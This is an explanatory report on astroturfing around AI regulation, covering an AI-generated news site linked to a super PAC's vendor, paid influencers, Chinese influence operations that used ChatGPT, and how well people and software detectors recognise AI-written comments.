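One article concerned John Sherman, a broadcaster and AI safety advocate who had said on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus emailed every organisation that Sherman's video production firm listed as a client, asking whether it would keep working with the firm. None agreed to comment, but the article reported that one had "privately indicated" it was no longer a client. That client may have left long before Acutus emailed. Still, such enquiries can damage a critic's business even if nobody reads the article.

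### From the website to the super PAC

Johnston's headline also claims that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. The claim rests on connections through two Republican consulting firms. Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm whose president, Patrick Hynes, lives in New Hampshire, names Targeted Victory, a larger consultancy, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC, Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with the stated goal of opposing state-level AI regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*.

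| Step in the argument | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A language model drafted most Acutus articles | Editing page, production records, detector results | Documented |
| "Michael Chen" was a program | References to a "reporter agent" in the code; no such reporter found | Inferred |
| Novus ran Acutus | Hynes's posts on X; articles that suited Novus clients | Inferred |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's published client list | Documented |
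| Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future | Moffatt's public role in both | Documented |
| A vendor of Leading the Future used Acutus | Leading the Future's own statement, which does not name the vendor | Documented, by admission |
| Leading the Future paid for Acutus articles | No contract or invoice is public | Unknown |
| OpenAI paid for or directed Acutus articles | No contract or invoice is public; the company denies funding the super PAC | Unknown |

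The case against Novus is circumstantial but fairly strong. Hynes had posted one Acutus article on X and shared someone else's post of another. An Acutus article quoted Hynes praising the New Hampshire governor's housing policy, which suited the state's home builders, who were a Novus client. The article didn't mention any connection between Hynes and the site. A different article attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law to rein them in. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, is also a Novus client. The article's internal source list included "PhRMA statements", although the published text quoted nobody from the group.

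This pattern is consistent with Novus operating Acutus, but also with Novus being a regular customer of a site someone else operated. Johnston's article includes no reply from Novus or Hynes, and the site never disclosed an owner.

The evidence that the super PAC Leading the Future funded the site is weaker. The client list shows that Targeted Victory hired Novus, but not for what work. Targeted Victory has clients besides Leading the Future, and any of them might have needed a public relations firm in New England. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". The site's mix of subjects also suggests that AI was a sideline. By Johnston's estimate, more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, and the beneficiaries included drug makers, the cryptocurrency lobby, cinema owners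 and several Republican Senate candidates.

In its reply, Leading the Future supplied a link that Johnston had only inferred. "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article," the super PAC wrote on X, as quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI. It added that it appeared "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

A firm paid by Leading the Future apparently used Acutus. The statement does not identify the firm or the articles, and the firm might have been using the site for a different client. Outsiders also cannot check the claim of ignorance. The broadband companies made a similar defence after the net neutrality fraud, but New York's attorney general could demand their vendors' records. Nobody has published such records here.

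### Is it OpenAI's super PAC?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million by June 2026, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. The super PAC and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million by mid-April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), so the Brockmans' share was less than a fifth. Calling the group "OpenAI's super PAC" attributes the president's personal money to the company and leaves out two donors who together gave twice as much.

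OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) states that the company has never donated to a super PAC and does not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". OpenAI also asks groups that lobby on AI to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing. The company had not answered Landymore's questions about Acutus when the article about it appeared.

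OpenAI and Leading the Future are less separate than the post suggests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave advice when the super PAC was being set up, although the company says Lehane is not currently involved. Brockman told WIRED that the donations served OpenAI's founding mission. In May, Nathan Leamer, who directs the super PAC's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, texted Transformer that the group had four funders. "OpenAI is just one of them," Leamer wrote, and later added that "the corporate funders all have a say".

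Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, told Transformer that neither the super PAC nor any of its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer was in a good position to know, but may have said "OpenAI" to mean its president. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so the public cannot settle the matter from its filings.

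*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Brockmans will not give the full $50 million they had promised.

None of this evidence connects OpenAI to the Acutus articles, whatever the company's relationship with the super PAC. Johnston raises the possibility that OpenAI's models wrote them, which would be awkward because the company bans the use of its products for political campaigning. The site did contain a file meant for ChatGPT, but such a file helps the chatbot read a website and does not indicate which model wrote the text.

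### Influencers, fake accounts and a list of supporters

Critics often cite Acutus alongside other campaigns by the same political network. Some of those campaigns are better documented than Acutus's link to Leading the Future, but most do not involve AI-generated text.

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering social media influencers fees such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message about China. Lorenz, who covers paid political influencers, received one of the offers herself. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said it aimed to present China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans. The suggested topics included jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir,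 Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, stresses that the agencies courted "left-of-center" influencers and that the ads were undisclosed.

In this case, the agency itself named its client, and Transformer adds that the agency reported directly to Josh Vlasto, who leads Leading the Future with Moffatt. The influencers were real people who had agreed to take part. But a creator who presents a sponsor's message as a personal opinion without mentioning the fee is astroturfing, even if no language model is involved.

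In November, Philip Dowdell reported a larger set of influencer campaigns in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by The Midas Project's Model Republic. He followed shortened links in posts on X and found that they passed through a tracking address that only one marketing firm, Urban Legend, appears to use. The firm pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Dowdell found more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns. Most of the posts had no disclosure, but one disclosure named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

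These campaigns don't appear to follow a single industry plan. Many attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic for being "woke". Others defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, while Build American AI was paying people to warn about Chinese AI. Competing clients could have hired the same firm.

There is some sign that one of the articles' publishers ran AI-written text. Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026, published unsigned policy editorials, and Urban Legend campaigns promoted every one from its first two months. Dowdell reports that the account's other editorials were rated as largely AI-generated. That makes it plausible that AI also wrote the promoted ones, but the rating does not cover them.

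In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The first mocked people who fear AI, while the second pretended to be one of them and posted violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle. Build American AI then acknowledged that an outside vendor was behind several of the anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed, according to Transformer.

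Astroturfing usually involves fake supporters, but an account like "John Doomer" poses as an opponent, whose threats can make the real opponents look dangerous. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* blames the super PAC itself. The admission supports the claim that a paid vendor ran fake accounts, but it doesn't establish that anyone at Leading the Future or Build American AI asked for violent posts or saw them beforehand. Neither Transformer nor Obsolete reports that a language model wrote the posts.

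Apart from Acutus, the anonymous account "Doomer Daylight" is the only case where the main accusation is about AI-generated text. Johnston, who was one of the account's targets, says it published AI-generated posts to fake grassroots opposition to OpenAI's critics, and counts it among the voices linked to Leading the Future. The Acutus article mentions the account only in passing and gives no detector results or proof of who ran it, so both the AI authorship and the link to industry remain allegations.

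A bigger network of fake accounts took Nvidia's side in the dispute over selling advanced chips to China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026) identified more than 400, which had posted thousands of times about the subject on X, Bluesky and Reddit since November 2025. The accounts posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and other ordinary people, mostly in America. They insulted members of Congress who wanted tighter export controls and attacked Anthropic over its views on AI safety.

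Johnston traced the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. The accounts had also promoted one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests the operation had several customers. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the network and had failed to find out who was behind it. Six accounts made the same argument in nearly the same words, so they probably shared a script, but a person or a model could have written it.

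Two further complaints concern real people and groups. Build American AI has boasted of nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, but Johnston says it built the list with extensive paid advertising. Charities and political campaigns also recruit this way. The list is genuine if people knew what they were signing, though clicking on an advert is a weak sign of commitment.

Johnston also cites accusations from April 2026 that OpenAI itself quietly organised a children's safety coalition to lend credibility to its own policies. Funding a coalition is lawful and common, so the charge of astroturfing depends on whether OpenAI hid its role from the public or from the groups that joined. Johnston does not suggest that AI wrote any of the coalition's material.

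### Groups that favour regulation

The side that wants stricter rules also has money and professional campaigners. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the super PAC network Public First to counter Leading the Future, according to Wikiwand's *Leading the Future*. Anthropic has helped fund Public First. It competes with OpenAI and would have to obey the same rules, so its support for regulation is no more disinterested than Andreessen Horowitz's opposition.

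Super PAC adverts from either camp can be misleading without being astroturfing. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advert told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither had an obvious connection to AI. But the adverts came from registered committees, which did not present them as the work of local citizens.

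Industry figures have complained about a coordinated campaign of fear. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper looked at influencers who warn about AI and at wealthy backers of the AI safety movement, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic. Lehane blamed the movement's rhetoric for a petrol bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive.

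These complaints are about donors and inflammatory language, not AI-generated articles or fake citizens. A safety group that secretly paid influencers to repeat its warnings would deserve the same criticism as Build American AI, but large donations to the movement do not show that any group did this.

Three of the articles in Dowdell's Urban Legend campaigns took a cautious or pro-safety line on AI. They are the closest known parallel on that side. As with the other articles, the evidence is tracking links that imply payment, usually with no disclosure and no named client.

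Advocacy groups also offer letter-writing tools, some of which can use a language model to vary the text. Like any form letter, these letters are legitimate if supporters agree to the text and can see who is behind it, whether they want a ban on superintelligence or the repeal of a state law.

No AI-generated campaign comparable to Acutus has come to light among groups that favour regulation. This is limited evidence of good behaviour, because The Midas Project and Lorenz, who did most of the investigating described here, were looking at industry. Leading the Future and its allies have the money and motive to examine their opponents just as closely, but have not produced an equivalent case.

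### The argument for one federal standard

Leading the Future has always been open about its main purpose. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) quotes its launch announcement, which described "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" that would back candidates who shared a "pro-AI agenda". The group and Build American AI then spent $10 million on a campaign for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on AI.

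The industry makes an argument familiar in American politics, that companies should follow one federal rulebook instead of fifty state ones. A developer offers the same model in every state, and fifty different sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting duties would be expensive to follow. A company the size of Google can afford that more easily than a start-up can. On this view, asking Congress for a single rulebook and raising money to elect sympathetic candidates are both ordinary politics. Opponents reply that federal preemption could remove state protections before Congress agrees on a replacement. Both sides are arguing about policy, and voters can judge their arguments knowing who is making them.

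Voters have pushed back. Piper writes that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law called the RAISE Act, gained support in a congressional race after Leading the Future attacked him. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics by late October in response to a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future eventually endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions of dollars against Bores.

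The defence covers the adverts and the donations that appear in public filings, but not a vendor's fake accounts or a nonprofit with secret donors that hires influencers who hide their fees. The super PAC could have argued openly for a federal standard and had more than enough money to do so, which makes the covert work hard to excuse as necessary.

### How many people read Acutus

Hardly anyone seems to have read Acutus before it was exposed. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, including the two from Hynes, and almost no mention of it in Google results. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) called the site a "dismal failure" with nearly no traffic, and reported in August that it had published nothing since Johnston's article. Acutus was one of many AI-generated news sites. By August, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was tracking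 more than 3,700 AI-generated spam sites, up from 277 in June 2023.

Counting links on X could miss some readers, however. Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers, and a lobbyist could have emailed one to a congressional aide as if it were independent news. The article on hiring by skills rather than degrees, which quoted Fuller, appeared eight days before a bill on that subject went to the House floor. The timing may be a coincidence, and there is no public evidence that any aide saw the article.

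Acutus also invited AI companies' programs to read its pages, presumably so that chatbots would repeat its articles. That can work even for sites with few human visitors. Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers drew on a group of fake local news sites, with unknown owners, about US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Nobody has shown that a chatbot cited Acutus.

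## Have foreign governments used AI to stir the American debate about AI?

People in China who apparently worked for government clients have used ChatGPT to write complaints about data centres in the voices of invented Americans. Almost nobody read the complaints. The case has mattered more since it was exposed, because some politicians, investors and lobbyists cite it, along with weaker evidence, to argue that China is behind the opposition to data centres.

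### Two groups of ChatGPT users

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, which it described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Users in the first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and hid their location, since OpenAI does not allow access from China. They mostly asked for short comments and comic strips in English about AI data centres pushing up household electricity bills. One request concerned a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. The users took the facts from a real regional newspaper. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results with links to genuine news stories.

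OpenAI thinks these users belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. The users asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which gave OpenAI evidence that an outside investigator would lack. One report described a plan for a Facebook presence with believable everyday personas, paid adverts and backup accounts in case the platform detected the operation. The same users asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it refused to write personal attacks. An ordinary spammer would have little reason to harass dissidents, so the request supports the link to the Chinese state. The request does not show which client, if any, ordered the cartoons about electricity.

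The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The users asked for the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also asked for text in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. OpenAI was less sure who these users were and could not say which institution they worked for. But their prompts used the vocabulary of China's police and asked about protests, petitioners and crowds in Shanghai, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform.

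OpenAI also tied this group to X accounts that began claiming in late 2025 that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. The company says the claims were false. None of the accounts appeared to post text from ChatGPT, so the evidence for the link is their behaviour. They reposted the group's material, and accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Most likely, the same operator ran both sets, though a firm selling reposts to several customers could produce the same pattern. The lack of an outside check is more of a problem because OpenAI was investigating attacks on itself.

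### How far the posts spread

OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who now leads the company's threat investigations, devised the scale in 2020 to compare influence operations by how far their material spreads rather than how many accounts they have.

| Category | How far the material travels |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
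| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream news media pick it up |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Most of the posts drew little or no visible reaction. OpenAI graded the operation on the assumption that they stayed on X, but elsewhere it says the data centre group's material appeared on several platforms, which would put the operation in Category Two. Under either grade, the operation failed to find an audience.

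OpenAI still considered the case important as a sign of what Chinese operators were trying out. In a precedent documented independently of OpenAI, the security firm Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute traced attacks on rare-earths companies to a pro-China network in 2022. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that some of the accounts had posed as Texans opposed to a processing plant (FDD, 2026).

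OpenAI can only catch people who use its products, and it has reported that China's more organised operations favour Chinese open-weight models. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes documents leaked in 2025 from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. The documents outlined a system of AI personas that would build psychological profiles of their targets and adjust what they wrote. One dossier covered 117 members of Congress. The account doesn't connect GoLaxy to the debate over AI, but it is a reason not to assume that a few ignored cartoons show the limit of China's abilities.

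### 200 accounts or 200,000?

In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. Of these, 200, or about one in a thousand, were posting about data centres and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X did not identify the accounts or their operator, or say how many people had seen the posts.

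Several reports overstated X's findings. Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, in the Daily Wire, mentioned the 200,000 accounts but not the 200 that targeted the AI debate. SC Media used the right number in its text, but its headline said all 200,000 accounts targeted that debate. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reported both figures correctly, but neither supports its headline. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, called the posts misinformation, although X had not called any of their claims false.

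OpenAI's findings had received similar treatment in June. Sharp (2026) was headlined *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, but OpenAI had carefully avoided making that claim.

Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, looked for the 200 accounts X had identified. He searched a Clemson archive of posts from suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, and X had suspended each of them after two or three posts. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill told Business Insider. X's announcement, which included screenshots of the cartoons, had 3.2 million views.

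Linvill also concluded that OpenAI had exposed the same operation in June. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* had already reported that X and OpenAI published the same illustrations. Their disclosures therefore overlap heavily and may describe a single campaign. But Michael Lucci, head of State Armor, which campaigns against Chinese influence in US states, presented the accounts X found as a separate discovery and as evidence of a "broader effort" to manufacture opposition to data centres.

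Linvill's search has limits too. It would have missed any account that never used that hashtag. The 59 accounts are also less than a third of the 200, and the other accounts may have done better. X could settle the matter by releasing the data.

### Whose evidence is it?

OpenAI depends on data centres, and so do the AI companies of Elon Musk, who owns X. Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building more of them.

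That interest gives both companies a reason to exaggerate China's role, so OpenAI's admission that the campaign failed is more believable than a claim of success would have been. Linvill's search supports the admission, since he confirmed that the posts existed and that hardly anyone noticed them, but he could not determine from the archive who paid for them. The attribution to a contractor for provincial governments is harder to assess because it relies on prompts and uploaded files that only OpenAI has seen.

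Outsiders used to be able to check more. When Twitter (now X) removed an influence network, it would give the network's posts to independent researchers, according to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* by Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory. In October 2022 it shared data on three networks it had linked to China and three to Iran, which had posted 705,864 tweets in total. About 84 percent of the tweets got no likes. DiResta concludes from such cases that evidence of effort doesn't show that an operation had an impact. She also has a stake, since her essay defends the work of the observatory, which closed under political pressure, but the tweet counts don't depend on her view of that dispute.

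### Russia, Iran and people selling clicks

*All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), by Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of online threats, covers Russia and Iran as well as China in the first half of 2026. Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in the three countries' state media, or about four a day. Russia's RT ran segments on local resistance to data centres, while Iranian outlets tied them to pollution and the military. This coverage is propaganda but not astroturfing, because outlets such as RT do not pose as independent Americans.

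The worst deception Alethea found concerned a data centre in Armenia. A Russian operation known as Storm-1516 used a fake version of the technology site TechCrunch to publish a story warning of a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. Another story, on a fake version of Gizmodo, carried a real journalist's name and claimed that the power supply at the site could not support the data centre. Alethea does not report that a language model wrote either story. Both targeted a single data centre rather than Armenia's AI rules, but they were invented outright, whereas the Chinese accounts had mostly exaggerated real news.

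Alethea also groups state campaigns with AI-generated Facebook pages run from Bangladesh, with names like "Life in Oklahoma". 404 Media found hundreds of such pages and blamed spammers, who make pictures of whatever Americans are angry about. One popular picture shows farmland with a message mown into it about not giving up an inch to a data centre. A page called "Indiana Life" had 44,000 followers, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), so that page alone had a larger audience than all the posts Linvill found. The people running these pages pretend to be locals, but their being in Bangladesh isn't evidence that a government is involved, and getting clicks would be enough of a motive.

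In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) accepts Alethea's facts but objects to putting such different things under one label. Richards argues that nearly every example of foreign influence in Alethea's analysis is a translation or repost of work by American journalists, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise would be dishonest. In its published analysis, Alethea still warns that foreign amplification, AI-made images and local anger could together disrupt permit hearings and county votes.

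### Turning the findings on American critics

DiResta mainly argues that China exploited an opposition it had not created. Foreign operators look for real grievances because those already have an audience, as Russian trolls did when they joined arguments about race and policing. Nimmo agrees, and told reporters that "the debate existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

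The polls fit this account. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites surveys by the news site Heatmap in which registered voters were evenly split on a nearby data centre in August 2025, but 71 percent opposed one the following May. Ninety unread posts in January cannot explain a change of that size. Masley, a blogger with little sympathy for the backlash, attributes the change to American media coverage and ordinary fights over land use. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data centre construction there in August. He accepted that China was trying to influence the debate but said he had acted because of what his constituents told him.

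DiResta worries that officials will use foreign involvement as an excuse to dismiss these people. She writes that some on the left made the same mistake when they blamed "Russian bots" after the 2016 election.

Accusations against domestic critics were circulating before OpenAI published anything. In May, Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a vast data centre project in Utah, claimed on Fox News that he had found "two cells" working for the Chinese government, and named a political consultancy and a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah. Both denied it. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), the nonprofit's tax filings showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about what it had taken in each year for a decade. O'Leary later said he had "no evidence", and now faces a defamation suit. He also agreed to shrink the project to a quarter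 of its planned size after the president of the state senate raised concerns.

Trade groups made the argument more carefully. They told Axios that foreign accounts were spreading dubious claims about data centres and that Congress should investigate, but admitted they could not say how many of the posts came from China or its proxies. Some of their examples repeated American news reports. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA replied that corporations avoiding legitimate criticism always blame "outside agitators".

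The argument in Congress has been more about funding than bots. Six days before OpenAI's announcement, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* reports that they pointed to funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment between American groups and people linked to foreign governments. TechNet, a technology trade group, called the evidence "compelling" and warned that adversaries would go to great lengths to hold back American innovation.

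Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote to the Justice Department on the day OpenAI published its findings, though he did not cite them. His letter, *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), concerns nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai. Cotton alleges that the Chinese government ultimately funds the network, and notes that nobody in it has been charged under the law requiring agents of foreign governments to register. He also criticised a panel on AI's dangers hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, because two of the four speakers had ties to the Chinese government. His stated reason for concern is that the United States needs data centres for its economy and military, though he grants that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs.

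Unlike a claim about bots, these claims require evidence that Beijing supplied the money and that the groups used it to oppose data centres at Beijing's direction. Linvill told NPR that he could not rule out quiet payments. Masley accepts that groups with a funder aligned with the Chinese Communist Party helped to block data centres in one or two places, alongside many angry residents. Even proof that Beijing paid the groups would not show why those residents objected.

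President Trump changed his position on China's role over the summer. On June 4 he denied that China was behind the opposition to data centres, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). By September he was writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Residents near an AI facility in Virginia had already told the South China Morning Post that they objected to noise, fumes and gas turbines, in a story republished as The Star's *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (2026).

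The charge has also spread from data centres to AI safety. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, reports that Musk called a former Anthropic employee's viral resignation post a psy-op (psychological operation). The former White House adviser David Sacks argued that the campaign to pause AI must be manufactured because China has no "doomer" groups. But China restricts independent campaigning on most subjects, so the lack of such groups there is weak evidence about whether the American groups are sincere.

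Beijing's public statements don't fit the theory well either. In September the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" when asked about the concerns of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The state-owned Global Times described his proposal to slow frontier AI development as part of a "silent AI Cold War" against China. China could be secretly encouraging a slowdown abroad while refusing one at home, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

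Siegel compares these accusations to President Reagan's 1982 claim that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement for a nuclear weapons freeze. A Soviet-backed organisation had funded some Western peace groups, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee reported that Soviet agents had "no significant influence" on the freeze movement.

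## Can AI-written comments be detected?

Most people cannot tell an AI-written comment from a human one by reading it. The best software usually can, but it does worse with very short texts, new models and writers trying to avoid detection. Even a small error rate can produce many false accusations when AI wrote only a few of the comments.

### Human readers

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes a test Max Weiss ran in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The federal Medicaid agency was taking comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to its health coverage for people on low incomes. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments about similar plans in 17 other states. A program then filed 1,001 of the model's comments over four days, making up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments in the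 docket. Some were written as if by a social worker or the parent of a sick child.

Weiss then asked 108 people, recruited online, to sort a sample of the docket into bot and human comments. They had all passed a screening test with more obvious examples, but they were right only 49.63 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. They tended to answer "human", and recognised only 31 percent of the bot comments. The human comments they mistook for bot comments often had typos, stray capitals or a leftover "[Insert Comment Here]" from a campaign's template. On November 4, the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were fake and withdrew all of them.

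The test was difficult in some ways. Weiss had discarded about half of the model's output as incoherent or off topic, and the readers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. An official with more time and the whole docket for comparison might have done better. But GPT-2 was a very weak model by today's standards.

Readers have not improved much since. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to spot AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. In another study, which used GPT-3, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, reports similar results from more recent tests. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of the AI texts and 64 percent of the human ones. The review appeared in April 2026 and does not cover models released since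 then.

People who use language models every day for their own writing are an exception. They identify AI-written nonfiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that gave it away. An agency might have a few such people on its staff, but they could not read a million comments.

### How a detector reaches its verdict

Most leading AI-text detectors are neural networks that learn from examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how the company behind Pangram, the detector that Johnston used on the Acutus articles, trained an early version. The developers started with human writing and had language models produce a counterpart to each text, which they call a synthetic mirror. For a restaurant review, according to *DAMAGE* (2025), the prompt might ask for a review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same length.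 Without this matching, a detector could learn to separate texts by subject rather than style, for example if all the human examples were about restaurants and all the AI examples were about tax.

In most of these pairs, the human and AI texts are easy to tell apart, so adding more pairs soon stops helping. The developers ran the partly trained detector on a much larger pool of human writing and added the passages it wrongly flagged to the training set, along with new AI mirrors. They then trained the detector again. This process, called hard negative mining, is meant to reduce false positives.

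GPTZero, a competitor, relies more on how predictable a text is. It measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies across the text.

A long document may have several authors, so Pangram divides it into overlapping windows and scores each one from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The Technology Policy Institute published the scores for a filing to the FCC by Embratel TVSAT, a satellite company. The first seven of the filing's 17 windows, which included the company's background and its position on foreign ownership, scored no higher than 0.04. Later windows on more routine matters scored much higher, up to 0.79 for a numbered list of proposals about reporting satellite positions. Seven windows exceeded the institute's cut-off of 0.5, and the filing as a whole scored 0.35. The most likely explanation is that lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used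 a chatbot for some of the rest.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn these scores into labels. With a threshold of 0.5, the Embratel list counts as AI-generated and the section on foreign ownership as human. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more AI text. The best threshold depends on the detector and the type of text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) calculated the thresholds that best separated human from AI text in its sample. For Pangram, the best threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A score of 0.79 therefore does not mean a 79 percent chance that AI wrote the text.

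Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what error rate it can tolerate. For example, it might accept no more than one false accusation per 200 human texts, then adjust each detector's threshold to stay within that limit.

False positive rates also depend on which labels are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". But when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's also rose sharply when they counted "mixed" labels. A claim that some share of a docket "shows signs of AI" may be based on this looser count.

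### How accurate detectors are

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated, at least on fluent prose of a few hundred words. The company's own *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041 percent for Pangram's newest generation, or about one human text in 24,000. Outside tests have not measured the rate that precisely, but they are broadly consistent with it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages used as a human-written control. The research group Epoch AI tested 495 passages by well-known writers from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4 percent. Zero in 495 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent, so Epoch AI's test alone could not show that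 a detector is safe to use on a docket of a million comments.

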